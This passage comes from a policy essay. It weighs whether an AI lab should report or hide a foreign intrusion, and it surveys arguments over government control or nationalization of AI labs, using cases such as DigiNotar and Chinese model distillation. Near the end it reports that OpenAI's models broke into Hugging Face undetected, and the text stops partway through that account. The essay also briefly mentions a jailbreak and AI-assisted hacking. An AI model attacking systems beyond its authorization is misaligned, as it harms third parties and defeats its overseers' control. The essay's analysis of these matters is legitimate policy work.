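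They doubted The Project mainly because of how AI companies are structured. Nuclear research in the 1940s had no equivalent of Google or Microsoft, whose AI work is closely tied to the rest of a business worth trillions of dollars. Taking over such a company or splitting off its AI division would bring enormous lawsuits and political resistance. It would also end the competition that many American policymakers credit for the country's lead in AI.

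Events in 2026 mostly support this account. Officials approved a list of Anthropic's customers and gained early access to new models without taking any ownership. However, the researchers expected control to grow as national security worries grew, whereas the sharpest dispute of the year was over the terms of a contract, and a judge undid part of the result. A lab can therefore win back some independence fairly quickly by suing. Lin temporarily blocked the first label within about a month of Hegseth's announcement, well before her final ruling in August.

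### The Cairo Review's stages and triggers

The Cairo Review agrees that the United States is already on the path of soft nationalization and describes three stages before an outright takeover:

- **Visibility.** Labs report on their models, computing clusters, security and incidents.
- **Conditional permission.** The government gets a say over some training runs and releases, and over who may use risky abilities.
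- **Operational integration.** Labs do classified work in secure facilities, depend on defense contracts, and give the government priority.

In this account, the government would seriously consider a takeover only if these stages failed to satisfy it, or after a crisis. Labs would more likely end up like defense contractors, privately owned but with heavy obligations.

The stages are more useful as a list of powers than as a timetable. In June 2026 the government controlled two releases, a second-stage power, although no federal law required labs to report even the theft of a model. Claude had been used for classified work, which is part of the third stage, since well before then. The article says that control may advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, which fits the events of 2026 much better than an orderly progression does.

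The Cairo Review also names four events that could push Washington toward the third stage or beyond. The first is a model crossing a widely recognized threshold of danger, for instance in hacking or biology. The second is military dependence on frontier models, because the armed forces would then insist on guaranteed access. The third is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough. The fourth is "loss of visibility", when officials learn too late about a major training run, a jump in ability or a deployment, or can't evaluate it independently.

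The reasoning behind this last trigger extends easily to a hidden intrusion, though the article doesn't apply it there. If China were running a stolen American model and the lab had known for months, officials would have learned too late about a very important deployment, and would have reason to doubt whatever else the lab told them. Concealing an intrusion could therefore lead to the government control that the lab was trying to avoid. The theft might also set off the geopolitical trigger, since officials in Washington could mistake a stolen model for a Chinese breakthrough. The lab's silence wouldn't prevent that, and could leave them with the wrong explanation for how China had caught up.

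These triggers are one analyst's judgment and have hardly been tested. The comparison with China adds some support to the forecast of indirect control. Beijing has much more power over private companies than Washington does, yet the article predicts that it will steer its labs rather than seize them, partly because a nationalized lab could lose its best researchers. The US government would have the same worry and face far more legal obstacles.

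### DigiNotar

In the Netherlands in 2011, an intrusion led the government to take over a company's operations. The company, DigiNotar, issued certificates, the digital files browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. An American security company had bought it that January for about $13 million. DigiNotar was small, but the Dutch state used its certificates for important services, including the system citizens use to log in to government websites.

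Hackers broke into DigiNotar's network in June 2011. By July 10 they were issuing false certificates in the names of other organizations, including Google. Anyone with the Google certificate and the ability to redirect internet traffic could pose as Gmail and read people's messages.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on July 19. It canceled the false certificates it found and hired outside investigators, but it told neither the public nor the Dutch government. It also missed the Google certificate, which somebody soon used to spy on people in Iran. Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm, later found signs that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them Iranian, had encountered the certificate.

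DigiNotar kept the break-in secret for about six weeks. In late August a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in Google's browser and asked about it on a public help forum. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft quickly moved to block DigiNotar's certificates, and the company admitted that it had known of the break-in since July. The Dutch government at first believed that its own certificates were safe and asked the browser makers not to block them. Then Fox-IT found that the hackers had also reached the systems that issued the government's certificates.

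Early on September 3, Interior Minister Piet Hein Donner announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and was taking over its operational management. The company apparently cooperated. Officials needed time to replace thousands of certificates without cutting off public services, and Microsoft agreed to delay its block in the Netherlands. Later that month a regulator ended DigiNotar's right to issue certificates for legally binding signatures, and on September 20 a court declared the company bankrupt.

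The DigiNotar case is the clearest known example of a government takeover after an intrusion, because the government had no other dispute with the company and acted within a week of the intrusion becoming public. It is weaker evidence about reporting, since DigiNotar didn't report the intrusion promptly. It also isn't certain that a state was behind the attack. An anonymous hacker claimed to be an Iranian acting alone, though the choice of victims suggests that the Iranian government benefited.

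An AI lab differs from DigiNotar in ways that make a similar takeover less likely. The intrusion destroyed DigiNotar's whole product, because a certificate is worthless once browsers stop trusting its issuer. A lab's model works as well after a theft as before it. The Dutch government also had to keep DigiNotar's systems running for only a few weeks while it found replacements, which is far easier than managing frontier research. It wanted to safely wind down the company's role, whereas a government that seized a lab would presumably want it to keep inventing things.

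The comparison with DigiNotar is closer if the intruders may have changed a model as well as copied it. Customers could then doubt every answer from the model, much as browser makers came to distrust every DigiNotar certificate. If the military depended on that model and had no substitute ready, officials might want their own people at the lab until they could replace the model.

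## Who welcomes government control and who opposes it

Officials who learned of an intrusion would already have heard conflicting advice about how much control to take over AI. Some writers want the government to guard the labs, some want it to own them, and others think either would be dangerous. Surprisingly few base their argument on foreign spying.

### Protection that a company can't provide

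The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes the argument for control that depends most on espionage in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He says asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a law requiring labs to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold thinks such disclosure is reasonable but won't stop a spy, and that the labs are more like private nuclear facilities than drug companies.

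He would regulate models according to how dangerous they are. The least dangerous would face almost no rules. Developers of riskier models would have to run safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy about particularly sensitive information, such as weights and new algorithms. For the most dangerous models, the government would audit the data centers, vet the staff, and treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

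A lab that feared mandatory rules and classified research would get both. But Arnold says a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary, and he wants the government to share the cost of security. He also backs a much milder bill that would have the NSA write a security playbook for sensitive AI systems.

Arnold is an unlikely supporter of new state secrets, because he has written a book on the failures of American open-government laws. His evidence is less impressive, since much of it comes from the Gladstone report and its unnamed sources. He also cites the FBI's statement that it opens a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, but that figure covers far more than AI.

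The best reply is that the government may not be much better at keeping spies out. Its security-clearance files were stolen, and its networks were breached in the SolarWinds intrusion. Some of the agencies that would help the labs have also become weaker. According to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Trump administration has cut the staff of the cybersecurity agency CISA by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from CISA's budget.

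This is a good argument against putting the government in charge of a lab's defenses, but a weaker one against government help. The NSA can watch hackers inside the hackers' own networks, which a lab can't legally do. It has also largely escaped the cuts, though it lost its leaders in a political purge in 2025.

### One careless lab

The leading labs often work on similar things. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, separately found weaknesses in encryption. A spy who can't get into the best-defended lab may be able to steal much the same secret from another. If Aschenbrenner and the Institute for Progress are right that a lab may fall behind when it tightens security alone, voluntary effort will leave security weaker than the country needs, even if every lab means well.

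This argument supports a rule that binds every lab, but the government needn't run the system itself. In August 2026 Amodei supported creating a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). FINRA is a private organization, supervised by a federal agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers and punishes those who break them. A similar body for AI could inspect every lab's security without putting officials in charge of research. But FINRA works partly because the law makes most brokers join. A careless lab could stay out of a voluntary body, so this alternative would probably need an act of Congress too.

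### A national race to AGI

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan group that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* quotes the recommendation as a sign that the government may seek more control.

The commission's plan was milder than its name suggested. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies the highest priority. The companies would have become heavily dependent on the government, but the commission did not propose to seize them.

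Its aim was also speed rather than security. An intrusion would help its case, because a stolen model would shrink the American lead and make the race look more urgent. But money for faster research would give spies more to steal, unless the labs became more secure first.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that nationalizing the labs would lose the race. According to TBPN Digest (2026), he argues that the original Manhattan Project succeeded through top-down control, but that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China. This is a strong argument against a single government lab, but a weaker one against the commission's actual plan, which would have paid private companies to do the work.

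The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator also makes a national-security case for a larger public role in AI. Its definition of public AI, which Lockwood quotes in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, combines publicly owned computing, data and model development with utility-style regulation. A government that built its own models would have less need to take over someone else's.

### Public ownership for other reasons

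Other writers want the government to own the labs because they distrust the people who run them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs shouldn't control a technology he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He also distrusts the companies' executives and worries about lost jobs and an investment bubble. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. However, the act no longer allows requisition, and the Constitution requires compensation.

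Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a government takeover only if the companies fail financially. They think this could happen because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months, and compete with free ones that are nearly as good. The government would turn the research side into something like a national laboratory, and local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or power utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

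Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big AI companies now. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sanders’ bill would share the profits and let the government block decisions that could harm Americans.

None of these proposals is based on the threat of espionage. Even Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, and his co-author Nathan Sanders don't mention the theft of models as a reason for public ownership. They want the most important models to become open and transparent, while Arnold wants to make such models state secrets. An intrusion might lead both camps to demand a larger role for the government, but they would disagree about what the government should do.

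Schneier and Sanders would also set researchers' pay at civil service levels and let those who objected leave. This is a serious security weakness, because those who left would take their knowledge of the lab's methods with them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, strongly opposes public ownership. He told fellow conservatives to fear a "Central Government AI" even more than a central bank digital currency, because such an AI could watch people, rewrite history and reward approved behavior. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* argues that a future administration could require union labor or American-made equipment for public data centers, which would make them slower and more expensive to build. Public ownership would also give the president a great deal of control over AI systems, though its left-leaning supporters assume that voters would control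 them.

### Slower research and nervous customers

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it is a mistake for the government to own AI companies, whether in part or in full. In his view, competition works because many companies try different ideas, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. Officials with a stake in the industry would have to choose which companies and techniques to support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing those officials.

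Thierer's best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. In the late 1970s President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of it. Kahn concluded that the board protected the airlines so thoroughly that abolishing it was the only effective way to help passengers.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is more concerned with money. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that labs recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of government delay is expensive. He adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve 100 approved companies.

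Foreign customers also have a stake in government control. In a June 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball recalled assuring people abroad that the United States would not switch off its models whenever it got angry. He thought the order against Anthropic that month had confirmed their fears. Ball had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, though he had made similar criticisms before.

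Most of these arguments are about the government owning labs or delaying their products, so they are weaker against security rules. The airline board set prices and kept out competitors. A rule requiring labs to guard their weights would do neither, although it could be expensive. A theft could also hurt a lab in the way Ball describes, since a competitor with a stolen copy wouldn't need months to catch up.

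Government research doesn't always stagnate, either. Schneier and Sanders point to the national laboratories, which contributed to spaceflight and nuclear power. The more serious drawback of military-grade security may be the loss of foreign researchers who couldn't get clearances, which Thierer doesn't mention in the essay.

### Rewarding friends and punishing critics

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a narrow security check can become a political one. In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it required security assessments for public AI services. Regulators later withheld approval until models reflected "core socialist values". Loesel fears that American officials who first ask for safeguards against hacking could later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

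His fear is plausible because officials have used other powers in this way. The R Street Institute essay notes that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. The government also used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* cites the Pentagon's supply-chain label for Anthropic as an example of what happens to companies that resist.

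Greg Lukianoff, who runs the free-speech group FIRE, warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself" (quoted by Thierer). He thinks a few private companies with government backing could be almost as dangerous.

Sacks is less consistent. He warned against government control of AI in June 2026 but also defended the order that took Fable 5 off the market. He seems to object much more to government ownership of AI than to the government blocking a particular product.

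Courts might correct political abuse, but they can be slow and can disagree with each other. In Anthropic's case, one court struck down a supply-chain label and another upheld a second one.

A better reply is that if the government left the labs alone, an unelected executive would hold the power to decide who could use the best models. Ma reports that Amodei himself thinks AI tends to concentrate power, though he blames the advantage of having more computing resources, not regulation. The danger of favoritism is therefore a stronger argument for clear laws than for having no rules.

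### Secret rules and private conversations

Writers concerned with the rule of law often accept that the government should oversee AI but object to how it has done so. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* examines the voluntary review system that President Trump set up in June 2026. His order lets developers and officials choose "trusted partners" for early access. It doesn't define the term or limit how long early access may last, so they could keep a powerful model among themselves indefinitely.

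The big labs might like this arrangement because they would help write the rules, and smaller competitors might never become trusted partners. One law firm quickly advised companies to approach the relevant agencies and try to qualify. A well-connected lab could therefore gain from the kind of government control that another lab fears.

The Brennan Center asks who would decide if the government and a developer still disagreed after the 30-day review. It also worries that companies could appeal directly to Trump, since some AI developers have donated to him or his projects. It wants Congress to set the testing standards and decide who is responsible, and says Congress could also create an independent authority, perhaps with the power to license models. A lab might consider that heavier control than it has now.

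The government has a reasonable case for some secrecy. If it published its test of hacking skills, labs could train their models to pass the test, and attackers might learn something from the questions. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the deadlines, the conditions for becoming a trusted partner and a way to appeal.

Ball has a broader objection to secrecy. He compares a society to a computer in which millions of people work on a problem at once. If only a few busy officials know what the newest models can do, nobody outside can point out their mistakes. Classifying AI research would make this worse, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he would be worried whoever was president.

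Surveillance worries people inside the labs too. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than allow mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal, and Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman promised the company would not take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI employee Leo Gao dismissed the deal's extra restrictions as "window dressing".

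Labs also hold huge numbers of private conversations. Officials who want to read a user's chats normally have to send the company a warrant or another legal demand, which the company can challenge. A lab with government managers would have less reason to challenge these demands. Users might be better protected in one respect, because the Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies, though they would have to rely on the government to enforce those limits against itself.

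### What the labs' leaders have said

Lab leaders have said little about nationalization. Answering questions on X after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Altman said he had thought about nationalization but that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. He also called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important". Semafor reports that he thought the government's treatment of Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent".

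Altman is fairly comfortable with the government owning a minority stake. Ma reports that he first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. When he met Bernie Sanders in 2026, he said he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies, but less than 50 percent (Fortune, 2026). Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) notes that a stake could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration. Altman may therefore see a small government stake partly as protection against something worse.

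Amodei's position is less clear. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker relayed a secondhand claim, from people he trusted, that Amodei had suggested Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Fortune (2026) reports that Baker took this to reflect a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the government would decide who could use the most advanced AI. In a long reply on X, Amodei supported rules that would constrain the frontier companies and said that courts could help spread power. He also backed the administration's position on testing. He did not say whether he would accept nationalization.

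Altman and Amodei both want a close relationship with the government, so they don't seem to regard all government involvement as a disaster. But they were talking about partnership in general, which is easy to favor, and neither was describing what he would do if China had just stolen his company's best model.

### Help without command

Several writers want the government to help with security or check the labs' work without taking over research. Under RAND's voluntary model, for example, officials would share intelligence and help vet staff. Loesel would keep model testing voluntary and leave it with the Commerce Department's testing center, which has evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024.

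Ball would accept more than this. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), he wants the government to supervise frontier labs as it supervises banks, by looking at the whole company rather than approving each product. In an emergency, the government could use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to computing power, but it wouldn't seize the company. He also supports independent organizations that would check labs' safety practices.

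In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht doubts that anyone can prevent tighter government control. He thinks officials will add restrictions after each scare, with model theft as one of the reasons. He expects critics to get the first version softened, but he thinks some of it will remain. He therefore wants to spread the new powers among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators before the intelligence agencies collect them all.

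Leicht wants Congress to pass even an imperfect law soon, because a law written in a panic would probably give the president more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed just after the September 11, 2001 attacks. If he is right, it would be a mistake to wait until a lab reports a major theft before starting to design rules for the labs.

He also suggests an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but can't regulate airlines. An AI version might suit a lab that had found an intruder, because the lab could report to people who would investigate what had happened but not decide whether it could release its next model. Their findings would still reach officials with more power, so this would reduce the lab's risk without eliminating it.

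Leicht's forecast is too pessimistic in one respect, because security rules don't always last, as the reversals after Salt Typhoon and SolarWinds showed. But he is right that some effects can remain after officials retreat. Anthropic's promise of early access outlasted the controls on Fable 5.

### Safeguards for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the government should run AGI research. Its author, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and asked what would make such a project less dangerous.

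She also describes a way to create one without buying or seizing a lab. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defense. If he reserved enough computing power for a government project, private companies might be unable to train their own frontier models. She warns that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

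Her seven proposed features are:

- **Fast warnings.** Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a model showed certain dangerous abilities. They could also dissent anonymously through a representative.
- **Pauses.** Either the leaders or the technical staff could stop work in an emergency, and the project would have to show that it was safe before each new stage.
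- **A board with legal power.** Congress would let technical experts approve or reject important decisions, such as training a new model.
- **Separate auditors.** One team would check how the project managed its risks, and another would estimate the chance of a catastrophe.
- **A geopolitics division.** It would follow rival countries' progress and prepare for crises, including the theft of model weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
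- **Verification research.** The project would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over the development of their successors.

For the fast warnings, she looks to CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

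She also wants the project's leaders to remain willing to stop. If they learned that they couldn't build AGI safely in time, they would need to negotiate with other countries instead of racing them. This conflicts with the commission's plan, whose only purpose was to build AGI first.

The proposals address some fears about a single government lab, since the board could overrule the project's managers and staff could raise the alarm. But the board would depend on a law, and Congress has not yet passed even a basic law on frontier AI. A president who hurriedly took over a lab after an intrusion would probably do so without most of these safeguards. The plan for stolen weights also shows that Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't assume a government project would be safe from spies.

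### Facts and trust

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Arnold and the supporters of voluntary security differ partly over whether a well-run company can keep a foreign state out. A confirmed theft from a lab that had followed the best available advice would strongly support Arnold's view, more than a theft through an obvious mistake that the company could have fixed without the government's help.

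How heavily security burdens a lab is also a factual question. Thierer and his opponents have no measurements from a frontier lab, so they argue by analogy to airlines and space programs. A lab could help answer the question by running part of its research under strict security for six months and publishing the results.

Evidence is less likely to settle who should control the most powerful models. Ackerman distrusts the companies' owners more than he distrusts a government that has taken their property, and Sacks fears government-owned AI more than privately owned AI. The Brennan Center's objections would partly disappear if a different administration rebuilt the agencies, but Ball's would remain. Amodei thinks ordinary people distrust companies and governments alike.

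A lab's report of an intrusion would mostly affect the disagreements about facts. It could persuade someone who trusted private security that the labs need help from the NSA, but it would give that person no new reason to let the White House choose a lab's customers or own its shares.

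## Whether keeping quiet avoids control

A lab that hides an intrusion avoids the government's response only if the government never finds out. If officials do find out, they will be dealing with a company that lost something important and then hid the loss. The lab therefore has to weigh the risk of reporting against the risk of discovery.

### Comparing the costs

Six quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

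- *r* is the chance that a report leads to government control.
- *C* is what that control would cost the lab.
- *H* is the value of the government's help, such as information about the intruder.
- *q* is the chance that the government learns of a concealed intrusion anyway.
- *s* is the chance that officials impose control after discovering the concealment.
- *D* is the cost of control in that case.

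On average, reporting costs the lab *rC* − *H*, and silence costs it *qsD*. Reporting is cheaper when:

*rC* − *H* < *qsD*

With the invented values *r* = 0.2, *C* = 100, *H* = 5, *s* = 0.4 and *D* = 150, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 from reporting and *q* × 0.4 × 150 = 60*q* from silence. Silence is therefore better only if *q*, the chance of discovery, is below 0.25.

Other invented numbers give very different answers:

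| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Silence pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 60*q* | 0.25 |
| The government's help is worth 15 | 5 | 60*q* | 0.08 |
| A report is twice as likely to bring control (*r* = 0.4) | 35 | 60*q* | 0.58 |
| Officials treat concealment no worse than a report (*s* = 0.2, *D* = 100) | 15 | 20*q* | 0.75 |

*C* also combines very different outcomes. A 1% chance of losing 2,000 to a takeover adds as much to *C* as a 20% chance of losing 100 to security rules. A lab can therefore reasonably worry about nationalization even if it thinks nationalization is very unlikely. But *C* should exclude any control that was coming anyway, which Aschenbrenner thinks is most of it.

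The comparison covers only the lab's own interests. Spies who got into one lab may be using the same method on its competitors, which can't look for an intruder they don't know about. In the original example with *q* at 0.1, the lab loses 6 by keeping quiet and 15 by reporting, so it keeps quiet. But if a warning would prevent a loss of 10 at each of two other labs, the three labs lose a total of 26 when the first lab keeps quiet and 15 when it reports.

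A lab could warn its competitors privately without telling the government. But any of them might pass the warning on to officials, so warning them would raise *q*. The comparison also leaves out anyone who is later harmed with the help of a stolen model.

### How often outsiders notice first

Nobody seems to have measured *q* for AI labs. The nearest statistics show how often hacked organizations first hear the news from somebody else.

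The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated in 2025. The victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside organization told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%.

Outsiders probably play a larger role in spying cases than these averages suggest. Ransomware gangs usually want their victims to know about the attack, and outside organizations broke the news in only 15% of ransomware cases. The share must therefore be above 34% in the rest of Mandiant's cases, which include espionage. In older Verizon data, unrelated third parties first noticed 52% of breaches at large companies, and almost all of those breaches were espionage, according to Dark Reading's *Did The Dog Bark In the Night?*

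Companies have improved since then. In 2014, Brookings' *What Federal Cyber Breach Notifications Really Mean for Business* put the share of victims who learned from outsiders at about two-thirds. It also reported that federal agents told more than 3,000 American companies in 2013 that they had been hacked, with the FBI making about 2,000 of those calls and visits. An agent would often show up with a badge and hand the surprised security team copies of the company's own stolen data, which agents had collected while watching foreign hacking groups.

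The government still does this on a large scale. By August 2025 the FBI had told at least 600 organizations that Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into American telecoms companies, was interested in their systems, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). Interest doesn't always mean a break-in, but the FBI can evidently learn a lot about one group's targets.

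Spies also tend to stay long enough for somebody to notice them. Half of the espionage intrusions in Mandiant's data went undetected for more than 122 days. In cases involving one stealthy backdoor, the average was 393 days. In Verizon's *2020–2021 Cyber-Espionage Report* (2020), victims took months or years to discover 69% of espionage breaches.

However, these statistics don't measure *q* directly. If a lab first learns of an intrusion from the FBI, the lab never had the option of hiding it from the FBI. *q* applies to a lab that found the intruder itself, and people outside the lab may not have seen that intruder.

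### What the government knew about its contractors

A Senate investigation comes closer to measuring *q*, though its evidence is more than a decade old. The military's Transportation Command moves troops and supplies and relies heavily on private airlines and shipping companies. In 2013 the Senate Armed Services Committee began checking how much the command knew about intrusions at those companies.

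The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* found at least 20 successful intrusions by sophisticated hackers in the year to May 2013, and attributed all of them to China. The FBI or a Defense Department agency knew of nearly all of them, but Transportation Command knew of two. The FBI had identified about half, and contractors had reported eight to a Defense Department center that collects companies' reports.

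An estimate of about half for *q* is probably too high. The committee built its count from the records of agencies and companies, so it would have missed any intrusion that a company hid and no agency noticed.

The gap between the FBI and Transportation Command may matter more to a lab than the percentage. Part of the government might learn of an intrusion without the news reaching anyone who could or would act on it. No rule stopped the agencies from telling the command, but some misunderstood the rules and others didn't realize that the victims worked for it. An intrusion at a lab might stay secret in the same way, with the facts in an FBI file that nobody at the Commerce Department has read. But a confidential report might get stuck at the FBI too, so this possibility lowers both *r* and the effective value of *q*.

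The FBI doesn't always tell victims of cyberattacks what it knows, so a lab could be hiding an intrusion from officials who already know about it. EPIC's *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019) describes a Justice Department inspector general's report that found serious problems in how the bureau notified victims.

### Who else might reveal it

Frontier labs rent much of their computing power, so a cloud provider may notice an intruder's traffic or a stolen password before the lab does. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Although this was distillation rather than a break-in, it shows that a lab's partners watch its traffic. Partners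 also talk to the government, as Anthropic learned when Amazon's chief executive mentioned the Fable 5 jailbreak to the White House.

Intelligence agencies may discover the theft by reading the thieves' messages or seeing a copy of the model in use. China is presumably their most important target in AI, but they may not see everything. On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected links to China had used an AI-driven tool called Artex to get into several US agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and the FBI. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carries the story, which Reuters could not verify.

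If the Times is right, a lab has a new reason, unrelated to regulation, to be careful about reporting. The spies it has just discovered might be able to read its report to the FBI. They could then destroy evidence or switch to another way in before investigators were ready. The lab could reduce this risk by making its first report in person.

Employees may be the most likely source of a leak. To remove a skilled intruder, a lab usually has to replace passwords, cut off people's access and search many systems, and it often hires outside investigators. This is hard to do without explaining why. OpenAI told its whole staff about the 2023 breach, and the New York Times reported it about fifteen months later. A lab could tell far fewer people, but that would make the intruder harder to remove. Outsiders can also expose a breach, as happened to DigiNotar after about six weeks.

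For a serious theft by a foreign state, *q* over several years is therefore probably above one in four, and perhaps well above it. If a spy read a few documents and left, it could be much lower. But a high *q* is an argument for reporting only if officials would punish concealment. In the one known case at a frontier lab, the government imposed no visible new controls on OpenAI after its silence about a 2023 breach became public. However, OpenAI said it had not believed that a foreign state was involved, and a lab that knowingly concealed Chinese spying would not have that excuse.

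Waiting also hurts a lab even if nobody finds out, because the lab can lose evidence of what the intruder did. Many companies delete their security logs after 90 days, and Mandiant warns that skilled intruders also destroy evidence. The lab may then be unable to prove that its weights are safe. If it reports later, or officials discover the intrusion, it may have to admit that the intruder could have taken everything.

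The government's help may be modest at first. The agents who visited companies in 2013 could offer suspicious internet addresses and dates but generally couldn't help with the cleanup. However, the government may know who the intruder is. One contractor in the Senate inquiry had too little evidence to tell whether its intruders were the kind of sophisticated hackers often linked to foreign governments. The FBI told another contractor that its intruders were hackers of that kind. Such information would help a lab that was unsure whether it had found a criminal or a spy.

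### When labs reported Chinese activity

Labs have already told the government and the public a good deal of embarrassing news. These disclosures give some idea of *r*, although none concerned an intrusion by a foreign state.

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The hackers got into some of them. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had no evidence.

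Some critics blamed Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) quotes the head of Consumers' Research, a conservative nonprofit, who said the company should spend less time on "woke AI" and more on protecting consumers from China. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify. But the report does not appear to have led to new controls on Anthropic. The Pentagon's threats three months later came from a dispute over military use.

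In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described Chinese efforts to copy their models by distillation. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

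These admissions did the labs little harm, at least in Washington. An article in Just Security proposes a three-stage response, all aimed at the Chinese companies. The government would first restrict their access to American technology, then create a sanctions program with penalties for the people involved, and finally freeze the companies' assets if they didn't stop. The article presents the American labs as victims whose own defenses can't solve the problem.

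The government took a similar view that September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Moonshot AI had supposedly redirected its effort to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The agencies told the labs to look for signs such as shared accounts that run day and night or new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also suggested secretly giving worse answers to suspected copiers, according to *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026). This advice came with no new obligations.

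When labs reported that China was copying their models, the government helped them and blamed China. But the labs had good reason to expect this. They wanted action against foreign competitors, and distillation through fake accounts doesn't necessarily mean a lab's security has failed. A lab would find it much harder to report that a spy had been reading its research for a year.

### When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face

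OpenAI got a much harsher response after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI did not know what the models had done until Hugging Face described the attack.

The main attack on Hugging Face ran from July 8 to July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 as a worried customer. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its models were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21. This chronology comes from OpenAI's own investigation, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

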